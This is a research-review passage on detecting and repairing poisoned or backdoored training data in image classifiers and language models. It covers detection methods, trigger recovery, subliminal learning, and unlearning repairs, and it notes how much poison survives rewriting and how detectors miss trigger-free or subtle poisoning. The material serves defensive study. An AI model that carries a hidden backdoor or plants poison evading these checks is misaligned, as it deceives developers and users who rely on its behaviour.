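Activation clustering, the other method, sorts the samples of each class into two groups by how strongly they activate the model's internal units. The model may label both a real airplane and a cat with a white patch "airplane", but it does so through different features, so the two kinds of picture should end up in different groups. But the sorting algorithm always produces two groups. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that it therefore reports a suspicious minority even in a clean class, so the paper's method flags the smaller group only if it makes up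 at most 35% of the class. That helps, but a clean class can also divide unevenly, for instance into many airplanes in the air and a few on the ground.

Both methods look for the traces a trigger leaves. Improta tested them on poisoned samples with no trigger, using three small models that write code from a description. These samples kept the original description but replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Neither method could separate them from the clean samples. A program that searches code for known security flaws also missed some of the insecure code and flagged some harmless code.

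Newer tests on language models are also discouraging. Draganov and colleagues applied spectral signatures, activation clustering and two related methods to poisoned question-and-answer data, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining samples. The attack still worked in every case. They used representations from a separate, general-purpose model, which avoids training on the poisoned data first but can't show what the victim model would learn from it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on three other programs that look for unusual text, and on a language model that judged each sample's quality and safety. Most configurations found none of the poisoned samples, which read like normal, on-topic examples.

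### Finding wrong labels

Confident learning, the method that Northcutt and colleagues used to look for mistakes in famous test sets, compares each label with a model's own opinion. The developer trains a model on part of the data and has it predict labels for the rest, so that it never judges a label it has memorised. For each class j, a program then computes a threshold tⱼ, which is the average probability that the model gives to j on samples labelled j. A sample with some other label is suspect if

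pⱼ(x) ≥ tⱼ

where pⱼ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class j for that sample. Suppose the threshold for "wolf" is 0.7. A picture labelled "husky" to which the model gives a 75% chance of being a wolf is then suspect. Having a separate threshold for each class allows for the fact that a model is surer about some classes than others.

When people checked the labels the method had flagged in those test sets, about half were wrong. That is far better than one in a thousand, largely because a few percent of all the labels were wrong.

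The method relies on the model learning the right answer from the other samples, so it fails when many samples share the same error. After Goel and colleagues' half-and-half swap of maple and oak labels, for example, a model would give both classes a probability of about 50% on every such picture, and the method couldn't tell the correct labels from the incorrect ones. If most of the maples were labeled "oak", the method would flag the correct labels. Backdoor samples can go undetected for a similar reason. A model trained on other cats with a white patch and the label "airplane" will predict "airplane" for the next one, so the method won't flag the attacker's label.

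Confident learning also needs examples labeled from a fixed list of classes. Most web text has no such labels, and a false sentence in an article isn't a labeling error.

### From a bad answer back to its source

If a model has already given a bad answer, a developer can try to work backwards to the training samples behind it. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate how much the answer would change if one training sample counted slightly more or less. For a training sample z and an answer q, the estimate is

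influence of z on q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

where g_z is the direction in which training on z pushes the model's weights, and g_q is the direction that makes the answer more probable. H is a table that describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A sample has a large positive influence if its push, adjusted for this curvature, makes the answer more likely.

The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate H. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous maximum of 300 million.

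Even when the estimates can be computed, they may be inaccurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. Approximating H introduces errors, and the theory assumes that training has reached a minimum, which fine-tuning may not do. More fundamentally, a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed samples or changed how much they counted in training.

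The direct way to check suspected samples is to retrain the model without them, but this takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for such checks, or almost eight months on one AI chip.

Poisoned samples add a further difficulty because they all train the model toward the same behavior. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-3.5 results that gives an attack success rate of 98.9% for 60 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000. The rate falls only to 98.8% if one of them is removed, but to 0.2% if all 60 are. A method that evaluates samples one at a time can therefore give each poisoned sample a low score, even though together they cause the whole effect.

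Tracing has worked well on a small scale. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) used a related method that compares how samples would change a model's internal representations instead of its weights. Among 4,750 clean fine-tuning examples and 250 harmful ones, it identified the harmful ones with nearly perfect precision. But harmful examples made up 5% of that data, compared with about one in a million in the pretraining example. The test also started from a harmful answer, which a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger wouldn't have.

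Better tracing could help settle real disputes. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and in 2025 used it to get past the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained on those repositories. The account they cite is partly by Pliny, so the case became known through the attacker rather than a data audit. To show that training on the text caused the behaviour, someone would have to trace the behaviour to those files or compare the model with one trained without them, and either method requires DeepSeek's training data.

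### Recovering the trigger from the model

Another approach is to examine the finished model instead of the training data. For an image classifier, a program can search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch may be a backdoor's trigger. Text is harder to search because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed gradually.

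The US government's TrojAI research programme settled on this kind of search and on statistical analysis of a model's weights as its two main methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that many detectors still worked on new model designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to other changes, such as the learning rate, length of training and type of trigger. A detector tuned on one laboratory's backdoors may therefore miss backdoors made by an attacker.

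Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It has the model produce text freely, looks for strings that keep recurring, and tests whether any of them changes the model's output and internal attention in the way a trigger would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a strong result for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The clean sample is small, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

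The scanner needs a trigger that the model can reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was a writing style, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it.

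A trigger may also be detectable in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned to agree with a user's wrong guess, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, whenever the question began with a certain phrase. The paper's method recovered part of the trigger from the fine-tuned weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors, although an attacker who knows the method can interfere with it. A backdoor from scraped text may be harder to isolate because it forms during pretraining, along with everything else the model learns, whereas fine-tuning makes a limited change to an existing model.

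Two studies of pretraining backdoors suggest why finding all the affected samples is so hard. Both looked at Gaperon, a family of open models whose makers deliberately planted a harmless trigger that switches the output language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) identified the ten attention heads, small components that pass information between words, that responded most to the trigger. Depending on the model, three to six of them were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The backdoor largely reused existing components, so there was no separate part to find, though Lasnier and colleagues think defenders could use the overlap. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the version with 8 billion parameters, a program reading the middle and later layers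 still classified the text as English when the trigger was about to switch the output to French. A monitor that only looked for French in those layers would therefore miss the trigger.

Knowing a backdoor's trigger doesn't always identify the bad samples. A search for a rare string will find every document that contains it, but if the trigger is any file path containing a company's name, the search will also return many clean documents.

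### Rewriting the text

Rewriting web pages with a language model before training could make poison harmless even if nobody finds it. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting four kinds of poison in documents that had passed the usual filters. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, paraphrase each document one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | What had to survive | Share of documents |
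|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's text after a trigger | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but usually without the trigger. Rewriting therefore works well against poison that depends on exact characters. To get the same amount of poison into the training data despite rewriting, an attacker would have to plant about 80 times as much gibberish, but only 1.5 times as much text if the poison is a false claim in ordinary prose.

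The rewriting model kept the claims because Graf and colleagues instructed it to paraphrase, not to check facts. A developer could instruct it to do both. The model would then correct some errors, but it would also add its own mistakes and biases to the pages it changed.

### Ordinary prose

The poison that best survives rewriting is also the hardest for a person to recognise. A checker would have to know how a particular computer system works to spot the false rule in one of Hu and colleagues' technical notes. Spotting a wrong drug dose or an invented date also requires knowledge of the subject. A filter could compare each claim with a trusted reference, but much of the value of web text lies in facts that no such reference contains.

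### Subliminal learning

A sample can also be harmful without containing anything false. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A program discards replies that contain anything except numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

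Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that the two models start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

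Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the student starts from different weights, its J is also different and the guarantee no longer holds. Even if both start from the same weights, the guarantee covers only the direction of the step, not whether the student will end up naming cats.

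Several results fit this condition. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, compared with 26.6% for a student trained on the original model's answers. A student from a different model family barely improved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is required, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier experiments.

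More recent evidence shows that a shared origin makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on numbers from teacher models that favoured an animal. When teacher and student came from the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

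Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the fine-tuning settings and on using the same background instructions in training and testing. In their experiments, it appeared when they trained a small set of added weights but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training a whole model, although a much smaller one.

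Subliminal learning shows a limit of inspecting samples one at a time. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing each number independently at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. In their smallest models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect. No single list looks suspicious, because the signal is in the number frequencies across thousands of lists. A developer could detect it by comparing those frequencies with a clean model's, but would need to know which model to use. It is also unclear which lists count as affected, since each contributes a little and none is wrong.

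Draganov and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary text. They secretly instructed teacher models to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and had them write brief answers to general questions. After two rounds of filtering, the answers no longer mentioned the subject, but training on them still changed the preferences of student models from other families. A language model given a full description of the attack caught fewer than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the rate at which such filters wrongly flag clean data. The same kind of filter had caught every poisoned sample in a conventional attack that used an odd trigger word. Paraphrasing the answers weakened the effect but didn't reliably stop it.

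The trait can still leave evidence elsewhere. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that approximately recovers a teacher's secret instruction from the dataset as a whole, even when students fail to pick up the trait. Questioning the trained model can also help. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their favourite things, a second model judged that something was wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

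These attacks are a more serious threat to fine-tuning data than to scraped web text. Draganov and colleagues' main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so clean data dilutes this kind of poison, unlike the gibberish backdoor that needed only 250 documents. A new model also usually begins pretraining from random weights, so it doesn't share an origin with the chatbots whose writing is on the web. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on text written by a closely related model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each machine-written sample, but text copied from a web page rarely comes with that information.

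## Repairing a model when only some of the bad data is known

A developer may discover bad training data only after a model is in use, and may find only some of it. Goel and colleagues call repairing such a model corrective machine unlearning. The developer has the trained model, its training set S_tr and the known bad samples S_f, and wants to undo the effect of all the bad samples, S_m. The fraction of bad samples identified is α = |S_f| / |S_m|.

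### Two measures of a repair

A repair can leave the fault in place, or it can remove the fault and damage the rest of the model. Goel and colleagues measure both with an accuracy score:

corrected accuracy = P(M(x) = y | x is in D_m)

retained accuracy = P(M(x) = y | x is not in D_m)

M is the repaired model and y is the correct answer for input x. For a backdoor, the corrected accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model identifies correctly. This is a stricter test than the attack success rate, which also falls when the model switches from the attacker's label to another wrong one, such as labeling a triggered ship a frog instead of an airplane.

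Both scores can vary with α, though retained accuracy varied very little. A method is better if it needs a smaller α to bring the corrected accuracy close to that of a model trained without any of the affected samples.

### Why retraining can bring the fault back

Most earlier research on machine unlearning concerned privacy. When a user asks a company to delete their photographs, the company knows exactly which samples to remove. The ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained without those samples. Retraining without them achieves this by definition, so researchers looked for ways to approximate it with less computation. Protecting privacy this way tends to make the model slightly worse, because the deleted samples are correct.

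Corrective unlearning deletes bad samples to improve the model, so the developer doesn't need to prove that the model has forgotten them. If someone mislabelled a photograph of a wolf as "husky", the repair has worked when the model classifies it as a wolf, even if the model retains information about the photograph. The main difference from standard unlearning is that retraining without the known bad samples is no longer ideal when α, the share of bad samples that have been found, is below 100%, because the new model still learns from the rest.

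Suppose a backdoor needs k poisoned samples and the training set contains m. Retraining without the known ones removes the backdoor only if fewer than k remain:

(1 − α) × m < k, or α > 1 − k/m

If an attacker planted 10,000 documents and 250 are enough, the developer has to find more than 97.5% of them.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that the missed samples do more harm when they have more in common. Random wrong labels hardly affect how the model classifies other images, but if the missed samples all share a trigger, the new model can relearn the backdoor from just a few of them.

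A developer could try to use the known samples to find the others. Goel and colleagues warn that results from learning theory suggest this may be impossible when the known samples are few and the manipulation is subtle. Each image in their main experiments consists of 3,072 numbers, and the developer knows of at most 500 poisoned images in the main backdoor test. Anyone who looked at those images would notice the white patch in the corner and could search for it, but the experiments test methods that don't rely on knowing what kind of manipulation to look for.

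### Five methods and two kinds of fault

Goel and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard datasets that each have 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They planted either a BadNets backdoor or a confusion between two classes. Each affected 1% of the training images, except for the confusion on CIFAR-10, where they used 10% because smaller amounts had no clear effect. They then tested five repair methods with α from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

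| Method | What it does | Average time (minutes) | Backdoor | Class confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the known bad samples | 49.9 | No improvement until α is about 80% | Improves steadily as α rises |
| Further training | Continues training the old model without the known bad samples | 10.5 | Poor unless most of the poison is known | Better than SCRUB |
| SCRUB | Pushes the model away from its old answers on the known bad samples, then restores its other answers | 16.9 | Somewhat better than further training | Worse than further training |
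| Bad Teacher | Makes the model's answers on the known bad samples random | 33.2 | Poor | Poor |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks the weights most closely tied to the known bad samples | 1.8 | Works at α = 10% | No improvement |

When the team knew 80% of the 500 poisoned images, 100 were left in the data. The researchers found similar trends in a version of the experiment with only 100 poisoned images, so 100 are enough to plant the backdoor. That explains why retraining didn't help when the team knew less than 80% of them.

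Class confusion has no such threshold. Correct and swapped labels start out equally common, so if the developer removes 10% of the swapped labels, the correct ones outnumber them 50 to 45. Each further removal increases that majority.

The team repeated the backdoor test on PCam, a set of lymph node scans labeled by whether they show cancer. Dampening again worked at low α, and retraining again needed most of the poison to be identified. SCRUB also did well this time, because when there are only two labels, pushing the model away from the wrong one leaves the right one. That advantage disappears with three or more classes.

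### Selective Synaptic Dampening

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced the method to handle privacy requests. The method finds weights that matter much more to the samples the model should forget than to the training data as a whole.

A program starts by measuring the importance of each weight θᵢ to a set of samples S:

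Iᵢ(S) = average over S of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The importance is high if a tiny change in the weight would strongly affect the probability that the model gives to the samples' labels. The program calculates it for the known bad samples and for the whole training set, and divides one by the other:

rᵢ = Iᵢ(S_f) / Iᵢ(S_tr)

It then compares this ratio with a threshold T. If rᵢ is at or below T, the weight stays as it is. If rᵢ is above T, the program shrinks it:

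new θᵢ = θᵢ × min(λ / rᵢ, 1)

where λ controls how strongly to shrink. If T and λ are both 50, a weight with a ratio of 40 doesn't change, one with a ratio of 60 keeps five sixths of its value, and one with a ratio of 800 keeps a sixteenth.

Foster and colleagues explain the design by comparing it with plain pruning, which sets weights to zero. Pruning every weight that matters at all to the bad samples would wreck the model, because most weights matter at least slightly to most samples. The threshold protects weights that also matter to other data. Shrinking weights instead of zeroing them avoids treating a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it.

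The method can work at low α because it involves no further training, so the model cannot relearn the backdoor from the missed poison. Missed samples do raise the importance of the backdoor's weights to the whole training set, but that importance is an average over all samples, and the missed ones are a small share of them.

Removing the backdoor with this method lowered the retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to 81.6%, which nearly doubled the number of errors. On CIFAR-100, the retained accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points. The other four methods left it almost unchanged or slightly higher in the backdoor tests.

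These results also depend on careful tuning. For each value of α, Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of T and λ and kept the best, judging by overall accuracy and by how many known bad samples received a new answer. At 1.8 minutes each, 50 runs would take longer than retraining, but most of that time is spent measuring importance to the whole training set, which a developer only has to do once.

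Goel and colleagues think dampening fails on class confusion because the fault isn't concentrated in a few weights. This fits the measured ratios, which were around 800 for some weights in the backdoored model but below 200 for every weight in the confused model. Another likely reason is that shrinking weights can remove a backdoor, which is an extra rule the model can lose without harm, but can't teach the model a distinction it never learned properly, such as the one between maples and oaks.

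### Less damage, and a single known sample

Some of the accuracy loss came from how Goel and colleagues chose the settings. About a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images belonged to the attacker's class, so their labels were correct. Rewarding a method for changing the model's answer on every known bad sample therefore also rewards it for making the model misclassify these images.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) changed the stopping rule. It shrinks weights more and more aggressively until the model's agreement with the labels of the known poisoned samples falls to 20% of its original level. It also changed the importance measure so that fewer weights get extreme ratios by accident.

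They repeated the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over every α from 10% to 100%. The figures for repaired poison are relative to a model retrained without any poison.

| Method | Poison repaired | Change in other accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | −5.7 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | 0.0 |
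| No repair | 18.2% | 0.0 |

With one known poisoned image, Potion repaired 68% of the poison on average, though results varied a lot. The original dampening method did no better than leaving the model alone. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, Potion took about 11 seconds and retraining took 141.

### When the known samples aren't a random subset

Goel and colleagues assume that the known bad samples are a random subset of all the bad samples. This is reasonable if the developer found them by checking random data. But finding 10% of the bad samples this way (α = 10%) means checking about a tenth of the corpus, which is possible with 50,000 images but not with billions of web pages. At that scale, the developer is more likely to learn of bad data from a tip about one website or one suspicious account.

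Samples found through a tip-off may share features other than the fault. Suppose an attacker has put the same trigger on pictures of ships, cats and trucks, but the tip-off reveals only the ships. Weights for recognising ships will then also have high ratios, because ships are much more common among the known samples than in the whole dataset. Shrinking these weights could make the model worse at recognising ships.

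The trigger might still be removable, since every poisoned ship image contains it. The result with one known image supports this, because one image can hardly represent all the others. A biased sample is a bigger problem when the fault has several parts. If the known samples are all maples labelled "oak", they contain no evidence that someone also labelled oaks as maples. If they are all false claims about one drug, they don't help correct the same source's false claims about another.

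The developer also can't calculate α from a tip-off. Finding 50 bad images in a random tenth of the data would suggest a total of about 500, but 50 found on one website could be all the bad images in the dataset or one in a thousand of them.

Some of the flagged samples may also be clean, a complication that Goel and colleagues left for future work. The formula for importance gives a rough idea of the effect on dampening. If a share q of the flagged samples is bad and the rest resemble ordinary data, a weight with a true ratio of r will have an apparent ratio of

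q × r + (1 − q)

If r is 800 and half of the flagged samples are bad, the apparent ratio is about 400, which still stands out. If only one in a thousand is bad, as can happen when a filter searches a huge corpus for 250 bad documents, the apparent ratio is 1.8 and the weight looks ordinary. A developer would have to check the flagged samples before using them.

Potion's stopping rule is more fragile. If half of the flagged samples are clean, a perfectly repaired model still agrees with at least half of the labels. Because Potion stops only when agreement falls to 20%, it would keep shrinking weights until it had damaged the model.

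### Methods for more than one kind of fault

A developer who doesn't know what kind of fault a model has can't choose the right specialised method. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues compared repair methods at different values of α and on faults that ranged from random wrong labels to a shared trigger. Each existing method worked in part of this range and failed badly elsewhere. Potion, for example, removed triggers well but failed on random wrong labels. They attribute this failure to the network storing unrelated mistakes in many different places, which leaves no small set of weights to shrink.

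The paper's own method, REM, lets the model learn from the missed samples but is designed to control where the model stores what it learns. REM adds new neurons to the network and weakens the fault in the original ones. It then trains on the remaining data in a way that directs the effect of bad samples into the new neurons, and removes or switches off those neurons afterward. In tests on two sets of small images with ten classes each, REM was the only method that performed well across the whole range.

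*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RELOAD. It takes one training step in reverse to make the model worse on the known bad samples, resets the weights most closely tied to them, and then trains on the remaining data. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD achieved high corrected accuracy even when only 10% of those images were known (α = 10%).

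This is surprising, because the last step trains the model on the 90 poisoned images that nobody found. They may be too few to restore the backdoor at that stage, in which case a larger attack would be harder to repair. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher removed the backdoor better than RELOAD but took much more computation. Bad Teacher had done poorly in Goel and colleagues' tests, so rankings of these methods can change with details of the experiment.

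### Repair without the training data

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't get its training data, so α is zero. They may still know what is wrong with the model, for example because a tester found the trigger. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair for this case that starts by making the fault worse.

They take a small set of other images, add the trigger and the attacker's label, and briefly train the faulty model on them. The change in its weights shows roughly which direction strengthens the backdoor, so they move the weights the opposite way:

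τ = θ_worse − θ_faulty

θ_repaired = θ_faulty − c × τ

For a backdoor, they choose the smallest c that brings the attack success rate on their own images down to 1%.

They tested this on CLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of images, after training it further on poisoned data. To score each repair, they multiplied the repaired model's accuracy on normal images by the share of attacks that failed. Their method averaged 90.3%, close to the 94.5% of models trained without the poison. Potion averaged 54.5% without the training data, mainly because it damaged the models when there was a lot of poison. Brief training on clean images scored 0%, because the attack still worked every time.

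Clean training did much better on wrong labels. In one CIFAR-100 test, 40% of the labels were wrong, and the mislabelled images in each class all had the same wrong label. Accuracy was 60.5% before repair, 82.2% after subtraction and 82.8% after training on a small set of correctly labelled images. A model that had never seen the wrong labels scored 89.4%. Clean training was also more accurate than subtraction on Clothing1M, a large set of real shopping photographs with many wrong labels, scoring 71.6% against 69.3%.

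The likely reason is that clean images contradict wrong labels but not a backdoor. Subtraction is still useful against wrong labels because the stand-in images can be labeled at random, while labeling them correctly requires someone to look at every picture.

The method depends on what the model learned earlier. When Mozafari and colleagues started from random weights, subtraction recovered only about 35% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, compared with 69% for CLIP. The method also needs a good imitation of the fault, and a developer who has found poisoned samples but hasn't recognised the trigger can't make more of them.

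### Repairing wrong labels

If the developer has a full list of the wrong labels, quick repairs can come close to retraining. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five methods on several kinds of labelling error. Further training on the correctly labelled data was often enough. When mistakes depended on what was in the picture, as they often do with human labellers, giving the mislabelled samples random labels and training briefly on all the data worked better. With half of the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong, this method came within about three percentage points of the accuracy from retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.1.

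They also used Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs, about 20% of them mislabelled. Random relabelling reached 73.1% accuracy in 41 minutes, while retraining reached 74.2% in about seven hours. Each figure comes from a single run, but a tenfold time saving is too large to be due to chance.

Deleting bad samples can also make a model worse. In another test, Santana and Cordeiro replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 pictures of other things and gave them random labels. A model trained on the mixture scored 95.1% on normal test images, but one retrained without the CIFAR-100 pictures scored only 91.0%. The researchers suggest that real photographs teach a model useful visual features even when their labels are meaningless. The retrained model also had only 20,000 images to learn from. The size of the gap may be unreliable, because a model trained with only 30% of the images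 replaced also scored exactly 95.1%.

### When all the poison is known and repair still fails

The methods that removed backdoors from images were mostly tested on poisoned pictures that shared a visible pattern. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tried harder attacks and gave the repair methods every poisoned sample, so α was 100%. They tested eight methods, including SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening, and allowed each about 10% of the computing power used for the original training.

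None of the eight methods could undo all the attacks. One attack made tiny changes to 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images so that the model would misclassify a few chosen pictures. The altered images share no patch, which may be why shrinking a few weights didn't fully remove the effect. Another attack gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a backdoor triggered by a particular word in a film review.

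A method that worked on one attack often failed on another. When the attack lowered accuracy on everything, further training on the clean data raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89% from retraining, but it usually failed against the attack on chosen pictures. Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the bad samples, helped against the attack on chosen pictures but reduced accuracy to chance after the general attack. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack when the developer knew all the poisoned samples.

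Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a common test can miss these failures. It asks whether the model is unusually confident about the deleted samples, which would suggest that it still remembers them. Most of the methods passed. The team then tried a more sensitive test, in which they added faint random noise ξ to some training images and kept a record of it. After the repair, they calculated how closely the noise matched the direction g in which the model's loss rises fastest as the original image changes:

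score = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the strength of the noise. If the model had truly lost all trace of the noise, the scores would average zero. No method passed this test fully. That doesn't mean the leftover trace would do any harm, since the noise was never meant to change the model's answers, but it shows that a model can appear to have forgotten samples that still affect its weights.

The researchers offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. The first is that poisoned samples move the weights further than the same number of clean samples, so undoing their effect takes more steps than a small budget allows. The second is that poisoned samples move the weights almost at right angles to the direction of clean training, so more clean training can't move them back. This fits Mozafari and colleagues' finding that clean training left a backdoor in CLIP fully intact.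 On this account, a repair has to use the bad samples or good imitations of them.

### Language models

There is much less evidence about repairing language models. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarise text. A program looks for poisoned training examples, then takes up to 50 small steps that raise the model's loss on those it found. Since the loss can rise without limit, the program checks the quality of ordinary summaries every ten steps and restores an earlier version of the model if quality falls below 95% of the original. With about 1,000 detected examples, the repair took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely affected ordinary summaries.

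*RapidUn* (2025) pairs some of the poisoned prompts with correct answers for the model to learn. This is easier than the problem Goel and colleagues posed, because the developer knows the right answers. RELOAD has also worked on a language model with 7 billion parameters, in less than eight minutes, but the task was to forget fictional authors, not to remove poison. It successfully forgot 1% of the authors, but forgetting 5% or 10% harmed the model's other abilities.

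If the bad data contained false statements, a repair must make the model forget them and also restore the correct answers. A model that learned that the capital of France is Berlin has to answer Paris once it has forgotten the false statement. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues cite Rezaei and colleagues (2025), who found that methods designed to erase knowledge from language models may fail to restore what the models knew before.

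All of these tests involved fine-tuning data. None covered the case where a language model learned a backdoor from scraped web pages during pretraining and only some of those pages are known.

### What a repair would cost at web scale

The time savings in these experiments may not carry over to large language models. Dampening took less than 4% as long as retraining in Goel and colleagues' tests, because measuring importance takes roughly one pass through the data and training took about 41 passes. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, so measuring importance on all of it could take nearly as long as retraining the model. A developer would have to estimate importance from a small random sample, which should be accurate enough for common patterns but less so for weights that matter only to rare subjects. Those weights could appear to matter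 only for the bad samples, and the repair might erase correct knowledge about a rare language or disease.

The time needed for further training is easier to plan. Pawelczyk and colleagues' limit of 10% would allow nearly five days for a model like Olmo 3, whose largest version took about 47 days to pretrain. That could be worthwhile against wrong labels or a general loss of accuracy, because clean data contradicts those errors, but a backdoor could remain afterwards.
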